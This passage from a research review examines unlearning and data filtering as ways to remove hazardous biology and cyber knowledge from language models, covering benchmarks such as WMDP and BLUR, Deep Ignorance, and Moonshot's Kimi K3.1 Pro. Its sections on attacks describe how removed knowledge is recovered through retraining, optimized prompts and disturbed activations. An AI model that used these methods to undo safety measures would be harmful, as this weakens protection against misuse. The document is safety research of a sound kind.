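The updates for mathematics, harmful answers and alignment all overlapped more than random subspaces would. The largest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics, although harmful training might be expected to overlap most with alignment, since it undoes what alignment did. Activations showed a similar pattern. In some models, harmful prompts shared more directions with mathematics prompts than with another set of harmful prompts.

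This is only an indirect warning for projection methods, because refusing a request is a behaviour and solving equations is a skill, and neither is much like a body of facts about viruses. The overlap measure also gives most weight to the directions with the largest changes, which CIR and MCU already assume are shared. Both methods look for hazardous facts elsewhere.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It redirects Zephyr-7B's activations while the model runs, which lowered accuracy on the WMDP cyber questions from 43.1% to 26.5% and MMLU by less than one point. The method leaves the weights unchanged, so it suppresses the knowledge rather than removing it. The result does show that activations on hazardous cyber questions differ enough from those on general academic questions for the method to target them. It is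 much harder to tell whether they also differ from activations on legitimate security questions, and the MMLU score, an average over 57 subjects, is too broad to show this.

### Changing the amount of overlap

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether overlap causes damage or merely accompanies it. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on the same Wikipedia articles, with different degrees of overlap between biology and other subjects.

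They reserved a few units in every layer for biology. For part of training, biology articles could update only those units, and the model learned a tenth of the other articles with those units switched off. That part ranged from 0% to 100% of training across the six models. As it grew, the activations for biology moved further from those for other subjects on three measures of distance, with most of the change between 40% and 60%.

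Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology from each model and compared the rise in loss on retained text at the same level of forgetting. With both RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent, the rise was about four times smaller in the least entangled models than in the ordinary model. With a method that pushes all the weights away from their starting values, the rise was only 1.3 times smaller, and the margins of error overlapped.

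The data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that overlap causes some of the damage. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training could also have changed other properties of the models. Their experiment also separated all of biology from everything else. A developer who wants to keep vaccine research has to separate hazardous from legitimate knowledge within biology, and the articles closest to the boundary were damaged most. Medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which the unlearning methods did not train on, were damaged more than the retained subjects.

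Overlap can also change after a model's original training. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds a loss that pushes the representations of forget texts away from those of retained texts. On a benchmark of news articles, this lowered a measure of overlap from 92.2 to 11.1 without harming performance on retained material. It also made the forgotten text harder to relearn. The reported results cover only news articles and invented biographies, which may be much easier to separate than hazardous and legitimate uses of the same virology.

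*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* measured how many directions remain free for updates when the protected texts come from dual-use subjects. The method it introduces, OBU, protects the directions produced by harmless questions about dual-use concepts and restricts updates to the rest. In the attention outputs of the last quarter of the layers, 8.0% of the directions held 95% of the harmless activity, which left 92% free.

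A smaller share of directions was free in the stream of activations that passes between layers. With 500 harmless questions, protecting 95% of the activity left 73.4% of the directions free, and protecting 99% left 41.0%. At the 95% threshold, the protected share of directions grew from 4.0% with ten questions to 16.0% with 100 and 26.6% with 500. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* concludes that a model can still be changed while its harmless dual-use knowledge is protected.

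That is true, but the number of free directions does not measure overlap. If 8% of the directions are protected and the hazardous activations lie almost entirely within that 8%, the other 92% are useless for unlearning.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

The 2024 WMDP paper already showed what happens when the retain set does not cover neighbouring subjects. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is harmless general knowledge, such as the facts that mitochondria supply a cell's energy and that ransomware is a type of malware. The middle level is expert knowledge, such as advanced virology and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form. The highest level consists of complete recipes for weapons and the means to attack power grids. They planned to remove the expert level, expecting this to remove the most dangerous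 level too, and to keep as much general knowledge as possible.

As Li and colleagues wrote, RMU "unlearns too much". They interpreted the heavy losses in virology and computer security described earlier as a loss of introductory knowledge. They blamed the retain set, because its Wikipedia articles gave RMU no information about where useful virology ends and hazardous virology begins.

They had tried to limit such damage by writing mostly about offensive knowledge, since a model that forgot biosafety procedures would be less useful to honest people. For chemistry, they published test questions but did not attempt unlearning, because they were unsure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

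NSRU later did little harm to the neighbouring subjects, so damage on this scale was avoidable, though NSRU may have limited the harm only by teaching the model to give safe replies.

Unlearning can damage a model's performance on unrelated topics as well as on the targeted text. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) made 100 small forget sets from ten Wikipedia topics and unlearned each one separately. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on other texts about the same topic and 2.4 times on unrelated topics. In a multiple-choice test of the same kind of model, accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively.

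Gradient ascent ran without a retain loss in these experiments, which explains why the damage was so severe. NPO and another gentler method raised perplexity on the forget set by at most 65%, but the damage still faded in the same order. Su and colleagues could also predict much of the variation between cases before unlearning anything, mainly from how similar the two sets of texts were. A developer could use such predictions to find retained subjects that need more protection, but only among subjects already listed.

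Even a carefully matched retain set may not be enough. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) built a benchmark of 2,583 pairs covering 68 dual-use concepts. Each pair has a harmful and a harmless request about the same concept, with answers to both. They taught several models both sets of answers, then tried to make the models unlearn the harmful ones with gradient ascent, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL. The harmless answers served as the retain set, so every item to be forgotten had a retained counterpart.

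Gradient ascent suppressed the harmful and harmless answers almost equally. On Qwen-2.5-3B, overlap in wording with the harmful answers fell from 0.68 to 0.12, and overlap with the harmless answers fell from 0.70 to 0.09. Before learning either set, the model scored 0.18 on the harmless questions, so unlearning left its answers to them further from the reference answers than they had been at the start.

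Kale and Harris also subtracted a harmfulness score from a helpfulness score to measure how well each model separated the two uses of a concept. All four methods scored well below a model that had learned only the harmless answers. The results depended more on the concept and the model than on the unlearning method, as one would expect if overlap sets the limit. However, none of the four methods uses projection, and the models had only just learned the answers, so the benchmark is weak evidence about hazardous knowledge learned in original training.

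### BLUR

BLUR, the benchmark that Hu and colleagues introduced with the Botox example, tests models on queries that combine material the model should have forgotten with material it should have kept. It extends four existing benchmarks: TOFU, WMDP, RWKU and a test on the Harry Potter books. Its simplest test joins a question from the forget set to one from the retain set. For a model that has unlearned Harry Potter, a query might ask what Harry sees in a magic mirror and then ask for the name of a kingdom in *His Dark Materials*, a different series. The model should still be able to answer the second part.

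Hu and colleagues rewrote WMDP's biology and chemistry questions as open-ended questions and paired each with one of 713 questions on seven college subjects. They applied gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB to Zephyr-7B. SCRUB trains a model so that its predictions differ from the original model's on forget texts and match them on retained texts. They also tried gradient ascent and NPO with a KL penalty, which keeps predictions on retained texts close to the original model's.

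The score is the share of the original model's answer that reappears, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. The original answer is the reference, so it scores 1.

| Method | Forget question alone | Retain question alone | Retain question in a combined query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
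| NPO with KL penalty | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Adding a hazardous question cut the score on the harmless one to about a third or less, but the answers were already poor when the harmless question was asked alone. Gradient ascent raised the perplexity of answers to retain questions, measured with the original model, from 1.4 to 108, and that of answers to combined queries from 2.1 to 574. After SCRUB, the perplexities were only 2.4 and 6.0.

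The fall from the second column to the third probably exaggerates the interference. Hu and colleagues compared the combined answers with the original model's answer to the retain question alone. But the original model would also have to answer both questions in a combined query, and may word the second answer differently. In a printed example, it explained the same mathematical theorem in quite different terms when the question came second. Hu and colleagues give no score for the original model's combined answers, so we can't tell how much of the fall comes from unlearning.

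Hu and colleagues also altered MMLU questions by replacing a wrong option with a term that is common in the forget texts. An algebra question might then offer three numbers and the name of a viral protein. The correct answer is unchanged and the new option is obviously wrong, but RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. Accuracy changed by less than two points for gradient ascent, SCRUB and both versions of NPO. RMU evidently reacts to virology vocabulary even in unrelated questions, which would be a serious fault in a model for nurses or veterinary staff.

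The last part of BLUR retrains unlearned models on harmless text. After a model was unlearned by gradient ascent on WMDP, retraining it on text loosely related to the forget set, but without the answers, raised its score on forget questions from 0.12 to 0.31. General college biology raised the score to 0.17. Meaningless placeholder text raised it to 0.15, so most of the small gain from college biology may be recovered fluency. The larger gain from related text is harder to explain this way, and it agrees with what Deeb and Roger found when they retrained models on separate facts.

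BLUR's results are a good reason to distrust benchmarks that keep forget and retain questions apart, but they do not measure the overlap that matters most for projection. The paired questions share no knowledge, so they test whether a hazardous question disturbs the answer to an unrelated one. Questions like the one about Botox would test whether a model can keep the medical use of a substance while losing the military one, but the scored WMDP pairs do not test this. Hu and colleagues also did not test any projection method.

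### Recombining harmless pieces

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model could be dangerous even if a method removed every fact in the forget set and left all the neighbouring subjects intact. They distinguish knowledge, which often consists of specific facts, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge across several fields. Each piece may be harmless and too useful to delete, but a model that keeps the pieces and reasons well enough can rebuild the capability from them. One of their examples is a model that reconstructs ways to exploit software from basic programming concepts.

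They add that removing knowledge can make a model less safe. A programming assistant that can no longer recognize security flaws may introduce them into its own code.

Barez and colleagues argue this point but report no experiment on how often models rebuild removed knowledge. The argument is still strong for anything a capable person could work out from a textbook, and it gets stronger as models reason better.

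This argument is much weaker for facts that nobody can work out from other knowledge. Knowing everything about locks does not tell anyone the combination of a particular safe. If a dangerous project depends on such an arbitrary fact, removing it creates an obstacle that reasoning alone will not overcome. A developer may therefore be able to separate specific hazardous facts from legitimate knowledge even where whole fields cannot be separated. Barez and colleagues themselves consider removing specific, identifiable data the most workable use of unlearning. Li and colleagues relied on similar reasoning when they designed WMDP. A weapon needs several components, so removing knowledge of some of them should reduce the hazard even if the rest remains.

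The best support for the reply comes from CIR and MCU, which together removed short biology facts durably and with little damage, although the researchers had filtered out questions that test skills. These results do not yet show that a real hazard depends on facts a developer could list and remove.

Rare facts may also escape ordinary unlearning. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how strongly each fact was connected to others. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more easily, with correlations averaging between 0.39 and 0.51. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the correlations became negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, so better-connected facts were less likely to survive. The paper attributes this to connected facts sharing parameters, which gradient ascent damages repeatedly. The correlations after unlearning are weak, but they suggest that gradient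 ascent does most harm to shared material and tends to spare isolated facts, the opposite of what a developer would want when removing a few rare hazards.

Removal also cannot stop someone who already has the missing fact, as Roger acknowledged. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that once a user supplies the fact in a prompt, the model may answer as it would have without unlearning.

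### Biology and cybersecurity

The disagreement over recombination differs between the two fields that WMDP covers most fully. Some biological facts are arbitrary, such as the temperature at which one strain of yeast grows best, which has to be measured and cannot be deduced from general biology. When a biological hazard depends on rare facts like this, they are a reasonable target for unlearning. But much of biology, including laboratory technique and an understanding of how viruses work, serves many purposes, such as developing vaccines.

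In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders rely more on the same skills. An administrator checking whether an update has fixed a flaw has to understand how the flaw worked. Defenders routinely read unfamiliar code and interpret network traffic, and the WMDP cyber questions test both skills because attackers need them too. Li and colleagues single out cybersecurity as a field in which unlearning may harm defenders as much as attackers. The recombination argument is also stronger here, because a model that can program well already has most of the knowledge it would need to recombine.

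Most published results show the same pattern. NSRU did more damage to knowledge near cybersecurity than to knowledge near biology. After relearning, the model unlearned with MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU had kept more of its cybersecurity knowledge than of its biology knowledge. RMU is an exception, since it damaged knowledge of virology more than knowledge of computer security.

Besides overlap, the forget sets may explain the difference. The cyber forget set covers its test questions less well than the biology one does, so some cyber knowledge may survive because the forget set never contained it.

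### Three outcomes under heavy overlap

When hazardous and legitimate knowledge share most of their directions, a developer who strictly protects the legitimate knowledge will remove little of the hazardous knowledge. OBU's results on Qwen3.5-4B seem to fit this pattern. The version that trains small adapters by gradient ascent lowered WMDP cyber accuracy only from 49.3% to 48.0%, and MMLU accuracy from 73.9% to 72.9%. The model's behaviour changed far more than its knowledge, as its rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%.

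*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* reports perfect accuracy on matched harmless questions, but this measures whether the model answers, not whether it answers correctly. The paper also reports that the model resisted relearning, but this means little because the model had only about one point of cyber accuracy to regain.

If the developer relaxes the protection of harmless activity or strengthens the removal, the model loses legitimate knowledge too. On Granite-4.2-3B, the same version of OBU lowered cyber accuracy from 38.4% to 28.1% and MMLU accuracy from 52.4% to 32.3%. Measured above chance, the model lost 77% of its cyber score and 73% of its MMLU score. Protecting 99% of the harmless activity instead of 95% raised MMLU accuracy to 43.3% and cyber accuracy to 33.3%.

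These OBU results have other possible explanations besides overlap. The protected directions came from ConceptGuard's harmless questions, only about 12% of which concern cybersecurity, rather than from general academic text, so much of the knowledge MMLU tests was unprotected. OBU also changes only attention outputs in the last quarter of the layers, which may be the wrong place to remove facts. However, no setting on Qwen, Gemma or Granite greatly reduced cyber accuracy without also greatly reducing MMLU accuracy.

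The remaining option is to remove only a narrow set of facts that can be separated from the rest of the field. CIR and MCU come closest to this. Legitimate users lose little, and the removal may hold back an attacker who doesn't already know those facts. But the model keeps the general skills of the field, including the ones an attacker would use.

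## Deep Ignorance and Kimi K3.1 Pro: leaving the material out of training

Deeb and Roger noted that most relearning tests lack a baseline model, one that never had the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) built language models that can serve as this baseline by filtering dual-use biology out of the training data and training from scratch on the rest.

### How the biology filter worked

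The filter had two stages. In the first, a large language model compiled a list of key terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set, and a text search flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. About 92% of the documents passed. The flagged ones could go to a classifier, a smaller language model that the team had trained on general text and on documents that experts had labelled as either hazardous-proxy or ordinary biology. The keyword search might flag a health notice that tells people to cover their coughs to avoid spreading pathogens, but the classifier would let it through. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

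O'Brien and colleagues compared three versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or word pieces), the last 50 billion of them from higher-quality and specialist sources. The baseline was trained on unfiltered data. The strong filter dropped every document the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the main data and 9.4% of the specialist data. The weak filter did the same to the main data but used the classifier on the specialist data, dropping only 5.0% of it.

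The filtered models did as well as the baseline on abilities unrelated to biology, as measured by MMLU without its biology subjects and three benchmarks of common sense and word prediction. The team scored the biology subjects separately and described the filter's effect on general performance as minor. However, these were modest models. The team stopped training the baseline once it reached about 50% on the WMDP biology questions, so it had little expert biology to lose.

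### Filtering compared with circuit breaking

The rival defence was circuit breaking, the method whose loss function Sondej and Yang started from. A longer version of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of circuit breaking that uses small adapters to disrupt activations on harmful texts while preserving those on harmless ones. Some runs added latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations to provoke the unwanted answers and trains the model to withhold them anyway.

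O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with a multiple-choice test and a cloze test. They removed multiple-choice questions that a model could answer by exploiting the wording. The cloze test doesn't present the options side by side, and its score depends on the probability the model assigns to each answer.

| Test | Stronger defence |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Circuit breaking |
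| Cloze questions | Filtering, with accuracy at chance |
| Sample questions and answers placed in the prompt | Circuit breaking |
| An optimized string of text placed before the question | Filtering, on average |
| Disturbing the activations, multiple-choice | Circuit breaking with adversarial training |
| Disturbing the activations, cloze | Filtering |
| Further training on hazardous-proxy biology | Filtering |
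| Further training on Wikipedia articles | Filtering |

Filtering the training data and adding defences after training work about equally well against an attacker who can only send prompts, but filtering works better against one who can change the weights. The team trained each model on the biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as those with defences added after training.

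Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. A general sample of articles supplies few of the answers, so most of the knowledge the circuit-broken models regained must have been in their weights all along, while the filtered models had none to recover. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) describes similar evidence from other recent work on removing knowledge after training, in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests.

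The tenfold advantage doesn't measure how well projection works, because neither of the rival defences projects its updates. CIR also resisted relearning far better than circuit breaking did. The attacks differed too. In the tests of CIR and MCU, the model was retrained on separate facts, while O'Brien and colleagues supplied the hazardous-proxy texts themselves. The published numbers therefore can't be used to rank filtering against CIR with MCU. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, partly so that others can study unlearning on them.

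Deep Ignorance also acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone equipped to run a hundred can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. The paper predicts that the main obstacle for attackers will be the shortage of good training texts, and notes that WMDP, a fairly harmless proxy, cost over $200,000 to make. It is unknown how much genuinely dangerous text an attacker would need.

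### Looking the answer up

A model can use a fact supplied in its prompt even if it didn't learn that fact in training. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the biology forget set. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

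Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely closed this gap, because it disrupts the model's processing of the topic even when the prompt contains the answer. But no defence or combination of defences withstood an attacker who first trained the model on the biology texts and then gave it the abstract.

The questions were so easy with the abstract that they tested little more than reading comprehension. A model that can find an answer in a paragraph may still be unable to combine many papers into a working plan. Even so, many models can now search the web, and filtering does little to stop them from getting information they can find there.

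Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic content, and found them not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. They speculate that this is because a scientific fact is precise and comes from few documents, whereas being abusive requires no particular knowledge. Sondej and Yang expected unlearning to have similar difficulty with tendencies.

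### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried something similar for cybersecurity, on a model about 400 times as large. Its launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, meaning that Moonshot trained the finished K3 much further. Moonshot intended to publish the weights and did not want them to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

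*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of the post's section on cybersecurity. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. It traced the improvement to security material mixed into the general data for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and the final tuning) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and training rewards success. Moonshot removed both for the release and kept the general coding tasks.

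It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores for two other models on the same test.

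| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The further training raised the score by 47.7 points over K3 with the security material removed, and would have raised it by 57.2 points with the material left in, so removing it prevented only a sixth of the gain. But the released model failed 19% of the tasks, twice the uncut model's 9.5%, and near the top of a test, a small drop in points can reflect a larger loss of ability.

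General coding skill probably explains most of this result. Exploiting a flaw when given the source code and a hint mostly requires reading unfamiliar code, forming a guess, trying it and finding out why it failed, and ordinary programming tasks train all of these skills. Attackers and defenders share them, as the WMDP cyber questions already showed. Anthropic similarly wrote in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that any cyber skill the model has probably comes from its general capabilities and not from targeted training.

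Targeted training can still matter. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on another system card, Anthropic deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, and the model cannot chain exploits as Claude Mythos 5 can. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* calls the model the best yet on some tests of coding and knowledge work but places it behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison isolates the effect of training much less well than Moonshot's does.

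Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained Kimi to hack and that the ability came from broad coding data. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the original mix included security tasks.

### What the nine-point drop leaves open

Moonshot's experiment cannot show how good a model would be at hacking if it had never been trained on security material. Moonshot made cuts only to K3's later training data, and pretraining had presumably already included a good deal of security material. The filter may also have missed some. Either would leave the released model with some security knowledge, so the 81% would overstate what general coding skill can do alone.

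The *Deep Ignorance* and Moonshot experiments differ in more than subject, so comparing them doesn't prove that filtering works for biology and fails for cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues filtered data from the start of training, used small models and tested recall of short facts, whereas Moonshot filtered late in training, used one of the largest open models and tested a practical skill. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap between chance accuracy and 81%.

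It is also unclear how much the cuts reduced the model's useful abilities. The released model is strong at programming. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it passed GPT-6 Astra on an independent index of general ability. But Maier gives no coding scores for the version without the cuts, which would be needed to measure their effect. It would also be useful to know whether the model got worse at defensive work, since Moonshot justifies the open release partly on the grounds that it will help organizations check old software for flaws.

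Independent tests of hacking ability appear to exist only for K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. In July, the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI models published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives K3's overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. There is also no published relearning test for K3.1 Pro, although such a test would have little to measure, because someone who trained the security material back in would need to regain only 9.5 points on Moonshot's test to match the uncut version.

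Moonshot aimed to keep the release behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, not to make it harmless. By that standard, a score of 81% can be acceptable, and the acceptable score will rise whenever the closed models improve.

### Deciding which texts are hazardous

Unlearning tends to damage concepts that hazardous and harmless facts share. Filtering avoids this damage because the model learns those concepts from the texts that remain.

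Filtering still requires someone to separate hazardous texts from legitimate ones. *Deep Ignorance* took its keywords from the WMDP biology forget set, the same source that most unlearning experiments use, so its filter inherited that set's definition of hazardous material. In the specialist data, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the keywords had flagged. Neither filtered model used the classifier on the main data. If the proportion was similar there, the keyword filter removed roughly 4% of all the baseline's training documents even though the classifier would have cleared them. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter because they considered missing a hazardous document worse than losing a legitimate biology text. A company that sells its model to hospitals and drug developers might well choose differently.

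A filter also has to keep or drop whole documents, so it can't remove one worrying technique from a paper on vaccine design and keep the rest. For cybersecurity, a filter strict enough to remove the underlying skill would have to drop much of the ordinary code that makes the model useful, and Moonshot kept that code.

The greater limitation is that filtering must happen before training. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used little compute, but a developer who recognizes a hazard only after training would have to train the model again from the beginning, an expense that unlearning is meant to avoid. Moonshot's decision to build on K3 shows how strong the incentive is to reuse a finished model.

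### No published use of projection in a leading model

As of early December 2026, no developer of a leading model appears to have publicly reported using projection-based unlearning in a model it released. The methods developers do describe are either different or too vague to classify. Moonshot removed data from its training set. Anthropic avoided certain training tasks for Opus 5. For the earlier Opus 4.7, ITPro reported, it said only that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", which could mean unlearning, filtering or something else. OpenAI's November 2026 summary of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, lists alignment training, sandboxed test environments, blocking and monitoring.

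Companies keep much of their training private, so one of them may have used projection without saying so. But the public experiments used much smaller models than Kimi K3.1 Pro. UUE's test on Yi-34B-Chat is among the largest of a projection method on hazardous knowledge, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is about eighty times the size of that model, with 2.8 trillion parameters listed on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page.
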